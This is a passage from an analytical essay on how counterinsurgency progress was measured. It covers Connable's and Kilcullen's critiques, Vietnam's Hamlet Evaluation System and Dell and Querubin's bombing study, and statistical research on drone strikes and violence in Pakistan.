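Connable set out his full argument in *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), a study for RAND. He began by noting that counterinsurgency doctrine leaves many decisions to local commanders because conditions differ from place to place, but the assessment system required every district to report the same numbers, which headquarters then combined. In the Second World War, analysts could show how destroying an oil refinery would bring Germany's surrender closer. Commanders in Vietnam and Afghanistan had no such clear goal, so their staffs had little basis for choosing what to measure and tended to count whatever was easy.

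The data then become less accurate, because units have to supply figures that they often cannot obtain and do not need themselves. This happened with Vietnam's hamlet scores, which rated how far the government controlled each settlement, and with the Afghan data. Connable reports that some officials openly admitted at large military meetings between 2009 and 2012 that they had falsified figures.

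Even accurate totals can be impossible to interpret. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Embracing the Fog of War* gives the example of two hamlets where roadside bombings increase. In one, a nearly beaten enemy is making a last effort, and in the other, insurgents are settling in among the residents. The total shows only that bombings increased. If bombings rise by five in one hamlet and fall by five in the other, the total doesn't change.

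Finally, RAND researchers interviewed an estimated 300 NATO officials who produced or received assessments of the Afghan campaign, and none described the process as useful or relevant to decisions. After the interviews ended in early 2012, ISAF made significant changes, most of which Connable considered improvements.

Connable proposed replacing the central totals with contextual assessment, in which local commanders describe their own areas, using whichever numbers matter there, and higher headquarters base their judgements on those accounts. He points to a report by American advisers in Phong Dinh province in February 1968 as an early model. The advisers wrote about what they knew, admitted what they did not know, and recommended ways to deal with the threats they described.

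This invented example shows how contextual assessment might work in one district. Bombings rise from four to nine a month, which a central database would record as an increase of 125 per cent. The district commander writes that six of the bombs were on a northern road that only the army uses. Residents warned patrols about four of those, and two new shops have opened nearby. The other three bombs were beside a police post in the south, where the elders have since stopped coming to meetings. The commander concludes that the insurgents are losing the north and may be gaining the south, and admits that nobody knows why the elders are staying away. Staff at the regional headquarters compare this account with those from neighbouring districts, add their own doubts and send everything to their superiors.

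An account like this can record a reaction that nobody had thought to measure, such as the elders' absence. But it does not lengthen the evaluation horizon, so if the commander's tour ends next month, somebody else has to find out what happened in the south. The evidence for the method is also thin. Connable judged in hindsight that the Vietnam advisers' accounts were more honest and accurate than the numbers. Comparing forecasts made by both methods for the same districts would be a stronger test.

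### Kilcullen's indicators

Kilcullen still measured progress with numbers but changed what he counted. The journalist Tom Ricks summarised his proposals in *Measuring Effects in COIN* (2010). Kilcullen rejected the body count because killing 20 out of 100 insurgents may leave 120, if the deaths bring in 40 recruits (r = 2 in the stock model). He also rejected counts of money spent and patrols sent out, which measure the army's activity rather than its effect. A fall in attacks on foreign troops could also mislead, because insurgents who already control an area may have nobody there to fight. He instead looked for evidence of decisions that Afghans had made for their own reasons.

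| Indicator | What Kilcullen expected it to reveal |
|---|---|
| Unsolicited tips, and how many prove accurate | Whether residents have confidence in the government and its allies |
| Bombs that residents report, compared with bombs that troops find | Whether residents will act to protect the security forces |
| Prices of transport and of vegetables from other districts | How dangerous and corrupt hauliers believe the roads are |
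| Cases taken to government courts and to Taliban courts | Whom people trust to settle disputes |
| Taxes paid to the government and to the Taliban | Whose demands people comply with |
| Where local officials sleep | Whether they feel safe and welcome in their own districts |
| New businesses and loan repayments | Whether people have confidence in the future |

A driver who expects ambushes or bribes charges more to carry goods, so the price of vegetables reflects how much danger and bribery many drivers expect on a road. Their judgement is informative because they can lose money or be hurt if they are wrong. Where people take their disputes is another indicator. A family that takes its case to a Taliban court has accepted Taliban authority, at least for that purpose. Kilcullen observed that the Taliban settled some land disputes justly to gain influence, and inflamed others to win the loyalty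 of one side.

These numbers still need a comparison group. Suppose oranges from another province rise from 40 to 60 afghanis a kilogram. A neighbouring district buys from the same market but uses a different road, and its price rises from 40 to 55. A poor harvest could account for 15 of the 20 afghanis, leaving 5 that might reflect danger on the road.

Research supports one of the indicators, the number of tips. Shaver and Shapiro found that tips in Iraq rose or fell depending on which side had killed civilians, as we would expect if tips reflect people's attitudes to each side. For most of the other indicators, Kilcullen gave reasons but no tests. He also warned that insurgents could manipulate measures that ISAF published. If they knew ISAF was tracking vegetable prices, for example, they could let food lorries through and attack everything else.

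Transport prices and tip-offs can change within days, so they might give early warning of a reaction, while loan repayments take longer to change. Kilcullen therefore wanted ISAF to keep a core set of measures and a consistent method so that analysts could follow trends and indirect effects over time.

### Why better indicators were not enough

ISAF did not measure progress consistently. In early 2009 its analysts combined numbers into weighted averages. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command that year, gave more weight to commanders' written judgements. General David Petraeus shifted the emphasis back to numbers in 2010, with results rated on a scale from red to green. General John Allen ordered another redesign in 2011. As a result, there was no consistent overall rating for comparing 2009 with 2012.

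*Why Operations Assessments Fail* (Schroden, 2011) concluded that efforts to measure progress in Afghanistan were doing more harm than good, and that the metrics were only part of the reason. In their later history, Mushen and Schroden describe several organisational causes. Officers lacked training in assessment. The same assessments had to help commanders plan and also to persuade politicians and the public that the war was going well. Some commanders chose metrics that supported the message they wanted to send. Demand for assessments was also greatest when progress was hardest to see, which is when people are likely to be most tempted to exaggerate it.

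Schroden found that official manuals gave assessment different purposes, from informing a commander's decisions to grading subordinate units, and that most contained little or no guidance on how to do it. These purposes conflict because an officer who must report a problem to get help with it has a reason to hide it if the report is also used as a grade. Changing the metric, for example from body counts to vegetable prices, would not remove that incentive.

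Downes-Martin (2011), in *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken*, agreed that the process was untrustworthy but argued that regional commanders had the authority and the means to fix it. Allen's redesign, which began operating in 2012, tested whether headquarters could fix it. Each command rated its progress on the campaign's main tasks against written descriptions of five levels, and explained its choices in much larger text boxes. Slides showed the commands' ratings side by side, so disagreements were visible. ISAF's own staff answered a set of strategic questions and said whether they expected progress, setbacks or no change over the next six months.

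Schroden, who helped design this system, considers it a best practice because it led senior commanders to discuss problems and act on them. That shows people used the assessments, which Connable's interviewees could not say of the earlier ones, but it doesn't show that the assessments were accurate. The commands were still assessing their own progress. Comparing each six-month forecast with what then happened would have been a better test of accuracy.

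### The case for counting

Defenders of measurement reply that campaigns need it. Tracking progress is the only way to learn whether a strategy is working, according to a Hoover Institution essay. Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon's analysis of the Vietnam War, acknowledged the body count's flaws but mostly blamed poor data and analysis, not the idea of measuring a war systematically.

Written accounts can be just as biased. Westmoreland's report for September 1967 described the morale and fighting spirit of one South Vietnamese corps as good without offering evidence. ISAF's analysts rejected a purely narrative system in 2012 because writers could easily manipulate it without a benchmark for comparison. They also expected it to produce the saw-tooth pattern, since each new unit would bring its own idea of what "secure" meant.

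The raw records were more informative than the totals that headquarters made from them. Condra, Felter and colleagues used such records to detect the delayed rise in Afghan violence after civilian casualties. They kept the date and district of each incident, so they could follow what happened in the same place over the following weeks. A national total would have mixed districts where troops had just harmed civilians with districts where they had not, making the reaction much harder to see. The study appeared in the same year as its last data, so commanders could have learned of the rise while they were still fighting. Some of Connable's objections still apply to this method. If units stop recording attacks, those attacks will be missing from the researchers' data too, and an average across many districts can't explain what a bombing means in one of them.

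## Vietnam's hamlet scores and the effect of the bombing they guided

American forces in Vietnam kept records on hamlets, the small settlements that made up each village. A computer turned these records into security ratings, which helped officers decide where to bomb. Because the computer rounded its results, two almost identical hamlets could receive different ratings. Economists later compared such hamlets to estimate how the bombing affected the insurgency.

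The hamlet ratings are the closest historical case to an AI system whose users act on its output before they know how people will react. Like today's targeting software, they reduced a large amount of information to a form that planners could use quickly.

### How the computer rated a hamlet

The United States and South Vietnam began the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967. At first, American district advisers gave each hamlet a letter from A to E based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the letters did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the United States hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective version. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, explain how the new version worked between July 1969 and 1973.

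Advisers, their subordinates and South Vietnamese officials visited hamlets and interviewed residents to answer 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some every month and the rest every quarter. They did not collect answers for hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled, about 3 per cent of the total. The computer grouped most of the questions into 19 submodels and scored each hamlet from 1 to 5 on each submodel.

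The computer calculated a submodel's score using Bayes's rule, a formula for revising probabilities from new evidence. It first treated the five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), as equally likely. For each answer, it multiplied the probability of each class by the chance that a hamlet of that class would receive that answer, then rescaled the five results to add up to 100 per cent.

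Suppose, using invented numbers, that a submodel has three questions, such as whether insurgents collected taxes in the hamlet, and that all three answers are reassuring.

| Class | Points | Chance of a reassuring answer in such a hamlet | Probability at the start | Probability after three reassuring answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 95% | 20% | 63.4% |
| B | 4 | 70% | 20% | 25.3% |
| C | 3 | 50% | 20% | 9.2% |
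| D | 2 | 30% | 20% | 2.0% |
| E | 1 | 10% | 20% | 0.1% |

The hamlet's score is the average of the points, weighted by the probabilities in the last column, or 4.499. The computer rounded this to 4, a B. If the chance of a reassuring answer in an A hamlet had been 95.1 per cent instead of 95, the score would have been 4.50003, which rounds to 5, an A. Dell and Querubin illustrate the cutoff with scores of 4.4999, which earns a B, and 4.5001, which earns an A.

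Nobody knew these probabilities to a tenth of a percentage point. For one submodel, the designers sent field officers a survey inviting them to help design "a Bayesian processor" and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The officers' estimates varied widely. The designers discarded those more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest. A question that belonged to more than one submodel could have different probabilities in each.

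The computer then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until it had one overall rating. To combine two scores, it averaged them and rounded down. If the hamlet in the example scored 4.7 on a second submodel, the computer would round that to 5, average it with the 4 from the first submodel to get 4.5, and round down to 4, an overall B. If the hamlet had scored 4.50003 on the first submodel, both scores would have rounded to 5 and its overall rating would have been an A.

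Planners received only this overall rating for each hamlet. They allocated most strikes in advance to fill a quota, and more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to current intelligence. When choosing targets, planners considered the rating along with the military's goals in the region, the position of friendly troops and the enemy's movements. When they were unsure whether to strike a hamlet, they more often spared it if it had a better rating.

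### Using the rounding as a natural experiment

Planners bombed hamlets where the insurgency was already growing, so comparing those hamlets with others would not show the effect of the bombing. A regression discontinuity design avoids this problem by comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff. Researchers fit one line to the outcomes on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff. If nothing else changes abruptly there, the cutoff must have caused the gap.

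The computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin had to recalculate them. They took the advisers' answers from computer tapes that had survived because lawyers subpoenaed them in a lawsuit involving IBM. They found the probabilities in uncatalogued documents at Fort McNair, a US Army post. Using the answers and probabilities, they could reproduce every rounded score and measure how far each hamlet's unrounded score was from the nearest threshold between two ratings. The main analysis covers about 12,000 hamlets, each in the first quarter when its score came close to a threshold.

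| Threshold | Approximate monthly chance of a strike just above it | Just below it |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 5% | 10% |
| B–C | 25% | 30% |
| C–D | 50% | 50% |
| D–E | 55% | Nearly 75% |

These figures count both air strikes and artillery fire in or near populated areas, because the questionnaire did not separate them. Across all four thresholds, scoring just below a threshold raised the share of months with a strike in the next quarter by 5.4 percentage points, compared with an average share of 28 per cent.

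A lower rating made a strike more likely but did not guarantee one, so the gap in outcomes at the threshold understates the effect of the bombing itself. Dell and Querubin corrected for this with an instrumental variable, something that changes the chance of a treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. Their instrument was whether a hamlet fell just below a threshold. The basic calculation is:

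effect of bombing = gap in the outcome ÷ gap in bombing

Between the rating and the American withdrawal, the share of months with strikes was 4.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a threshold than in those just above it. The published estimates imply that the hamlets just below were also about 4.5 points more likely to have an active village guerrilla squad. Dell and Querubin put the ratio of the second difference to the first at 1.03. The average hamlet had strikes in 26 per cent of months, so moving from no bombing to the average makes a squad 27 percentage points more likely (0.26 × 1.03).

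This calculation assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the bombing. Taken literally, a ratio of 1.03 means that a strike every month would make a squad 103 percentage points more likely, which is impossible. The 27-point figure depends on the same assumption, because it scales up a 4.4-point difference in bombing to 26 points.

### Checking the comparison

Hamlets on either side of a threshold should have been alike before they were rated. Dell and Querubin compared 43 characteristics in the preceding quarter, including Viet Cong attacks and the share of households with a motor vehicle. Two differences were statistically significant at the usual level, about as many as chance would produce. Both concerned food or manufactured goods, so the estimates of economic effects deserve extra caution. Viet Cong attacks on troops were also similar on both sides of the threshold from 1964 to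 1969.

Advisers could have spoiled the comparison by adjusting their answers to push hamlets over a threshold. This would have been difficult, because they never saw the unrounded scores and the probabilities were secret. It would also have left an unusual number of hamlets just above the thresholds, and Dell and Querubin found no such cluster.

In a 1969 trial run, the computer calculated the scores but planners did not receive them. The trial therefore served as a placebo test, which looks for an effect where the supposed cause is absent. The share of months with strikes in the next quarter was 1.6 percentage points lower for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it, but the standard error was 1.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The rounding affected bombing only after planners began to see the ratings.

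The instrument would also fail if the rating changed something besides the bombing. In the quarter after a rating, Dell and Querubin found no difference at the thresholds in ground troop activity, naval attacks, local defence force activity or the presence of development teams. But over the longer period, going from no bombing to the average level raised by 17 percentage points the chance that friendly troops operated nearby in a given month. Dell and Querubin interpret this as a response to worsening security. If they are right, the long-run estimates include the effects of what those troops did.

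### What the bombing did

The results below compare a hamlet with no bombing to one with the average amount, from the quarter after its rating until the American withdrawal. The ranges come from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Estimated change, percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active village guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
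| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
| Participation in non-communist civic organisations | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

The direction of most of these effects is much clearer than their size. The ranges may be too narrow, because the usual formula can understate uncertainty when an instrument changes the treatment only slightly. As a separate check, Dell and Querubin randomly reassigned the hamlets' distances from the thresholds 1,000 times. None of these shuffles produced a gap in guerrilla squads as large as the real one, but 52 produced a gap in attacks as large as the real one, so the evidence on attacks is weaker.

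Village guerrilla squads were made up of part-time fighters who lived in the village, so an increase in them suggests new recruitment rather than experienced units moving in. Recruiters could still have neglected neighbouring villages to concentrate on the bombed ones. Dell and Querubin looked for such spillovers within ten kilometres and within the same Viet Cong administrative district. They found little evidence of any, and the spillovers they did find were mostly in the same direction as the effects on the bombed villages.

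Bombing quickly reduced security. Dell and Querubin used all the available security questions to estimate the probability that a hamlet belonged to the more secure of two groups. Compared with no bombing, average bombing lowered this probability by 19 percentage points in the next quarter and by 17 points over the whole period. The quarterly data can't show whether security improved briefly in the first weeks, so there is no evidence that the effect changed direction. Local administration and schooling changed more slowly, with no clear effect in the first quarter but significant declines over the longer period. An evaluator who stopped after three months would have seen the loss of security but missed the damage to local government.

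Other measures used at the time would have made the bombing look more successful. The air force preferred to count missions flown and tons of bombs dropped, which rose with every raid regardless of what the villagers did. Recorded Viet Cong deaths also rose near the more heavily bombed hamlets, so the body count would have suggested success even as guerrilla squads became more common.

American officials expected the threat of bombing to deter villagers from helping the insurgents. Leaflets told residents to ask the Viet Cong to leave, but unarmed people had little way to force them out. Bombing was also inaccurate. Half of the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common aircraft, landed more than 447 feet from the target. Dell and Querubin think that anger at civilian deaths was probably the main reason for the reaction. Lost income could also have made joining the insurgents more attractive. The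 economic effects were weaker and appeared later, but they caution that the economic data are too noisy to rule this explanation out.

Most of the outcomes come from the same questionnaires as the ratings, and advisers might have exaggerated Viet Cong activity near bombed hamlets to justify the strikes, or played it down to make the strikes look effective. Connable's evidence that staff falsified wartime figures makes this a serious concern. But separate opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers also found that residents of hamlets just below the thresholds perceived more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the police as less effective. South Vietnamese officials continued the questionnaires for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effect on security in that year was statistically indistinguishable from the earlier estimate. American advisers' incentives therefore probably don't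 explain the whole result.

The estimates apply only to bombing that depended on the rounding. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its rating, so the study can't show what well-informed strikes achieved. About four-fifths of the hamlets were near the A–B or B–C threshold, where conditions were relatively secure. These hamlets had fewer insurgents than Viet Cong strongholds, and bombs that fell there may have been more likely to hit civilians.

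### How the bombing changed the next rating

When security fell after a strike, advisers recorded more Viet Cong activity in the next questionnaire. The computer then gave the hamlet a lower score, which made planners more likely to bomb it again. Hamlets that fell just below a threshold continued to receive more strikes in later quarters, even though rounding had caused only the initial difference.

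The strength of such feedback depends on how much each round of bombing adds to the next. Suppose the rounding adds 10 percentage points to the share of months in which a hamlet is bombed, and the resulting loss of security adds 5 points the next quarter, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on (the numbers are invented). These later additions eventually total 10 points, so the feedback doubles the extra bombing that the rounding caused. If each round added as much bombing as the one before, the difference would never fade.

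Better data would not have stopped this feedback. Unlike the rise in recorded crime in the predictive policing example, the fall in a hamlet's rating reflected a real change, if the advisers answered truthfully. Planners learned of it within three months. But they could not tell from the rating whether the insurgents were advancing anyway, which might have justified more bombing, or whether the bombing had helped the insurgents.

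A conventional accuracy test could have made the problem look like a success. An evaluator who checked in 1971 whether hamlets with low ratings later had more insurgents would have found that they did, partly because low ratings led to bombing and bombing strengthened the insurgency. Similarly, the bank's high interest rates caused some of the defaults it had predicted. Data from the 1969 trial run would have tested the ratings' predictions more fairly, because planners had not yet acted on the ratings.

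The evaluator would have needed a comparison group to learn the effect of the bombing. Wartime analysts could in principle have compared hamlets on either side of the thresholds, as Dell and Querubin did, if somebody had programmed the computer to save the unrounded scores.

### Evidence from the same war

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) had already studied the bombing of South Vietnam with a different instrument. According to Dell and Querubin, Kocher et al. used an index of Viet Cong activity in July and August 1969 to predict where bombs would fall in September. They concluded that bombing increased Viet Cong activity between September and November.

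Dell and Querubin object that earlier Viet Cong activity is not a valid instrument, because it can affect later activity without any bombing. Suppose the index is 60 in some hamlets and 20 in others, and stays there until November whether or not they are bombed. Planners bomb half of the first group and a tenth of the second. Dividing the 40-point gap in the index by the 0.4 gap in the share bombed gives an instrumental-variable estimate that bombing adds 100 points, although in this example it has no effect. Kocher and colleagues' conclusion agrees with the later study's, but a method with this flaw adds little independent support for it.

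Dell and Querubin also compared two American strategies along the boundary between two military regions. The Army relied mainly on heavy firepower in one region, while the Marines placed small units in villages and supported schools and health care in the other. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region had fewer Viet Cong attacks and were less likely to have armed insurgents, and survey respondents in that region had a better opinion of Americans. This fits the bombing results, but the two services also differed in other ways, such as how they rotated officers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of firepower.

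### Evidence from Afghanistan, Iraq and Chechnya

The reaction in Vietnam appeared within a quarter. In Afghanistan, Condra, Felter and colleagues found a delayed rise in violence, over six weeks to six months. The two findings are compatible, because a quarterly measure would combine any quiet first weeks with the increase that followed. However, the Afghan study examined incidents that killed or injured civilians, while the Vietnamese data include every strike near a populated area, even if it hurt nobody.

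Condra and colleagues found no comparable rise in Iraq, but Shaver and Shapiro measured a fall in tips there, which suggests that residents did react. Someone who looked only for revenge attacks could conclude that civilian deaths had no consequences, even though the army was losing information.

The clearest contrary result comes from Chechnya, where Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied Russian artillery fire on villages between 2000 and 2005. Siroky and Dzutsati describe a Russian practice of firing at random intervals on random days, without evidence of enemy movement. Lyall matched shelled villages with similar villages that were not shelled and compared how insurgent attacks changed in each over the same period.

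Lyall found that shelled villages afterwards had 24 per cent fewer insurgent attacks than the matched villages. Deadlier or more destructive shelling did not lead to more attacks. Lyall suggests that shelling can disrupt the insurgents' supplies and turn residents against fighters whose presence draws fire. Residents may then petition the insurgents to stop, form their own defence groups or side with the government. Lyall warns against relying on the testimony of victims who became insurgents, because it leaves out people who considered joining and decided not to.

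The Chechen comparison depends on how well the villages were matched. Random firing times help rule out that soldiers were responding to recent attacks, but they do not make the choice of village random. If the shelled villages differed in some unrecorded way that also made attacks decline, matching would not remove the difference. The Vietnamese comparison is more reliable because tiny differences in a score that nobody saw decided which hamlets fell below a threshold.

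### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. The clearest increases in Vietnam were in the presence of guerrilla squads and political organisers, but the estimate for attacks was less certain. Lyall measured attacks. A village could gain recruits and still have fewer attacks, for instance if its fighters were in hiding or had joined a unit elsewhere.

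Where and when attacks are counted could matter for similar reasons. In *Random or Retributive?*, Siroky argues that earlier findings of less insurgent activity in targeted places and in the short term do not prove that indiscriminate violence is effective. A man whose house was destroyed by artillery might attack a checkpoint 30 kilometres away, or wait a year before attacking. Comparing attacks near his village over a shorter period would miss both responses.

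Another possible explanation is the amount of force. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes the researcher Zhukov's study of violence in Chechnya by month and region from 2000 to 2012. The results suggest that a government does worst when it uses some repression but not enough, because it provokes rebels who can still fight back. If so, Russian shelling may have been heavy enough to suppress attacks while the bombing of Vietnamese hamlets was not. But the United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of South Vietnam. If some level of bombing would have suppressed the insurgency, one of the heaviest bombing campaigns in history did not reach it in the hamlets that Dell and Querubin studied.

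People in the four wars also had different ways to respond. A Vietnamese villager could join a part-time squad without leaving home, which may be why the reaction there was so fast. Condra and colleagues similarly attributed the difference between Afghanistan and Iraq to how much the insurgents needed recruits and feared informers. In Chechnya, residents may have blamed the insurgents for bringing artillery fire on them. To test these explanations, researchers would need to measure recruitment, informing and attacks over the same length of time in several wars.

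## Statistical studies of violence after targeted killings

Targeted killing is the planned killing of a chosen member of an armed group, often by drone. It should give residents less reason for anger than shelling or bombing because it is meant to spare them. Most of the recent statistical research on whether it reduces violence concerns Pakistan, where the United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes from 2004. Nearly all of them hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a region of seven districts, called agencies, on the Afghan border. *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2019) notes that Pakistan allowed no American ground troops or other American air strikes there, so researchers can study the drones' effects without having to separate them from those of other American operations. Some strikes targeted men whose identities the United States did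 not know but whose behaviour fitted a pattern.

Researchers disagree about whether these strikes reduced terrorism, partly because they counted different kinds of attack, in different places and over different lengths of time.

### Disruption and blowback

Johnston and Sarbahi, in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), describe two ways strikes could reduce violence. The first is disruption, in which militants who fear drones travel and meet less and find it harder to organise attacks. The second is degradation, in which militant groups lose leaders and skilled members whose replacements are, on average, less capable.

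Blowback is an increase in militant recruitment, support or violence caused by the force meant to reduce them. Strikes that kill civilians or violate a country's sovereignty may anger people, some of whom then join the militants or give them money and shelter.

| | First week | Six months | Several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption and degradation | Fewer attacks, because militants are hiding | Fewer attacks if strikes continue or the dead are hard to replace | A weaker group that is more likely to collapse |
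| Blowback through recruitment | Little change, because recruits need time to join | More attacks | A larger group, if recruits outnumber losses |

Both can happen at once. As in the stock model, a fall in violence during the first week doesn't rule out recruitment that shows up later. A rise that week is also hard to interpret, because existing members can take revenge without anyone new joining.

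### The week of a strike

Johnston and Sarbahi counted terrorist attacks on civilians and other non-combatants in each of the seven agencies from January 2007 to September 2011. They compared weeks with and without drone strikes in the same agency, controlling for anything that affected all the agencies that week. The comparison shows cause and effect only if the exact week of a strike is largely random. They argue that it is, because cloud, a shortage of drones or the working hours of the officials who approve strikes can all delay a strike.

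An agency had 0.88 militant attacks in an average week and 0.68 in a week with a drone strike. Johnston and Sarbahi call this a fall of about five percentage points, but a drop from 0.88 to 0.68 is 23 per cent. They also estimate that one more strike per agency per week would reduce deaths and injuries from 2.77 a week to 1.73. They warn that this probably overstates what drones could achieve, since even in 2010, the peak year, each agency averaged only one strike every three weeks. Attacks fell further in weeks when a strike killed a senior militant. Attacks within 150 kilometres did not increase significantly, so the militants do not seem to have simply moved to nearby areas.

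Johnston and Sarbahi checked for effects of strikes in the previous five weeks and found no consistent decrease or increase in attacks. They conclude that their findings do not support claiming an effect beyond the week of the strike, and that their data cannot test whether strikes increased recruitment.

Even the one-week result is open to question. If a drone strikes on a Friday, the attacks from Monday to Thursday count towards the same week, although the strike cannot have prevented them. Mahmood and Jetter add that militants who are reorganising may carry out fewer attacks and also move around more, which makes them easier to hit. The drop in attacks would then look like a result of the strike, even though the reorganising caused it.

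*Are Drone Strikes Effective in Afghanistan and Pakistan?* (Jaeger and Siddique, 2018) examined the same period but counted violence by the Taliban and al-Qaeda in both countries. Strikes had a stronger effect on this violence in Pakistan than in Afghanistan. Mahmood and Jetter report that, in this study, Taliban attacks rose in the first week after a strike and fell in the second. In an invented example, a group that usually carries out 10 attacks a week carries out 12 in the first week after a strike and 8 in the second. It has brought two attacks forward without adding any. An evaluator who stopped counting after the first week would report a backlash, so a short horizon can make a policy look worse as well as better.

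### The effect of drones that do not fire

Militants may change their behaviour because drones are overhead, whether or not one fires. Comparing weeks with and without strikes misses most of this effect, because the threat is present in both.

Mir and Moore studied the whole drone programme. According to Rigterink's *The Wane of Command* (2020), they compared parts of the tribal areas where American drones were free to fly with parts where they were not. They found that the programme substantially reduced violence. Saeed and Spagat report in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan* that Mir and Moore attributed 75 per cent of this reduction to militants anticipating strikes. Militants restricted their movements, and trust within their groups broke down. Rigterink writes that earlier work by Mir described leaders who stopped using communication devices and lost contact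 with their fighters for months.

The estimated effect of drone strikes depends on which months are compared. Suppose an area has 20 attacks a month before drones arrive. Once drones are patrolling, it has 14 attacks in a month without a strike and 12 in a month with one. Comparing those two months gives a reduction of two attacks. Comparing the month with a strike to a month before the drones arrived gives a reduction of eight, and if nothing else has changed, six of those come from the drones' presence alone. Similarly, if evaluators of the benefit-fraud system compared weeks when it flagged many claims with weeks when it flagged few, they would miss the false claims that people no longer filed because they knew about the system.

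The areas where drones could fly were not chosen at random, so Mir and Moore's estimate depends on the assumption that, without the drones, violence would have changed in the same way in those areas as in the areas where drones could not fly. The estimate also covers only the tribal areas, so it cannot show whether strikes provoked attacks in the rest of Pakistan.

### Using the weather to estimate the effect of strikes

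Mahmood and Jetter compared attacks after calm and windy days. They used wind as an instrumental variable, as Dell and Querubin did with the rounding of hamlet scores. Drones are light and hard to fly in strong wind. According to an American military guide, the limit for a typical drone is a cross-wind of 15 knots. Gusts in the main target area exceeded that speed on almost a quarter of days from 2006 to 2016.

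An ordinary regression found no relationship between the 420 strikes in those years and attacks over the following week. Using the wind method, however, Mahmood and Jetter estimated that each strike led to 4.4 more attacks a day throughout that week, and concluded that strikes caused 16 per cent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan. The published version, *Gone with the wind* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2023), raised this to "up to 19%", with more than 3,000 deaths. *Killing to Multiply?*, an MHRC summary by the same researchers, gives a range of 10.7 to 12.5 per cent.

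These shares do not follow from the estimates. To get 16 per cent, Mahmood and Jetter multiplied 4.4 by the average of 0.1 strikes a day, which gives 0.44 attacks out of a daily average of 2.85. But that counts one day of extra attacks for each strike, and the estimate covers seven. Over a week, 4.4 extra attacks a day add up to about 31 per strike, or roughly 12,900 for all 420 strikes. The whole country had 11,461 recorded attacks from all causes in those years.

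The main estimate in the published version is lower, at 2.9 extra attacks a day. It implies about 8,600 extra attacks, or three-quarters of the total, and even the bottom of its 95 per cent range implies about a quarter. The working paper also found that the daily effect was about as large up to 60 days after a strike, which would mean more than 100,000 extra attacks. These totals come from multiplying the daily effect across all 420 strikes, although the estimate may apply only to strikes that wind might have prevented. That objection would also apply to Mahmood and Jetter's own figure of 16 per cent, which relies on the same multiplication.

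Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on “Gone with the Wind”*, found a likely reason for the estimate's implausible size. They reproduced all the published results, and the main finding held in three of their four checks. In the fourth, they compared days only with other days in the same year. A statistic for how well wind predicts strikes then fell from 19.4 to 1.06, below the minimum of 10 that researchers usually want. The estimated effect became 3.7 fewer attacks a day, with a standard error of 5.1, so the true effect could easily be zero or an increase in attacks.

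Calmer years had more strikes, but within a single year calmer days did not reliably have more, and in 2013 and 2014 windier days sometimes did. The original result therefore depends largely on comparing calm years with windy ones, and many other things changed between those years, such as the strength of the militant groups. This could also explain why the effect seemed to last for 60 days, because a difference between years would not fade within a few weeks. Strikes may still have had an effect, but wind is not a credible instrument for measuring it, and the estimated size is not credible either.

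Saeed and Spagat used different instruments and counted only suicide bombings, from July 2008 to 2016. One instrument was the weather, because cloud and rain obstruct a drone's cameras and the lasers that guide its missiles. They also used the closure of Shamsi air base in November 2011, which made drone missions harder and came after NATO had accidentally killed 24 Pakistani soldiers. They estimate that each strike caused about 0.4 suicide bombings in the same week and about 1.6 over four weeks, and they attribute 27 to 33 per cent of all suicide bombings to the strikes. Here too, an ordinary regression showed no clear relationship.

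Most of the extra bombings were 100 to 300 kilometres from North Waziristan, the agency with the most strikes. If this is right, a study of the tribal areas alone would miss much of the reaction. But Saeed and Spagat's tests suggest that their prediction of strikes depended more on the base closure than on the weather. The closure divides the period into years before and after a single date, so anything else that reduced suicide bombings after 2011 could look like an effect of fewer strikes. Saeed and Spagat allow for the army's main offensives and some individual years, but cannot account for every change.

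### Leaders who died and leaders who escaped

Rigterink used the luck involved in drone strikes to compare militant groups whose leader died in a strike with groups whose leader survived one. A leader may leave a building just before a missile hits it, or survive with wounds.

Of 443 drone strikes reported between 2004 and 2015, 137 were aimed at a named person described as a leader. An independent project at Stanford University recognised the target as a leader in only 45 of these, which suggests that reports often exaggerate the targets' importance. Of the 45 strikes, 15 killed their target and 30 missed. Before the strikes, trends in violence were similar for groups whose leader was killed and groups whose leader was missed. Strikes became more likely to kill their targets over time, so Rigterink allowed for changes that affected all 13 groups in a given month.

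Groups that lost a leader in a strike carried out 47.7 per cent more attacks worldwide in the second month afterwards than groups whose leader survived. The increase was 70.3 per cent in the third month and 52.5 per cent in the sixth. The estimates for the other months were positive but could be due to chance. An evaluator who stopped after one month would have found no clear change. There was no detectable effect after the seventh month. Attacks did not fall significantly between the eighth month and the fifteenth, so the groups do not seem to have merely brought planned attacks forward.

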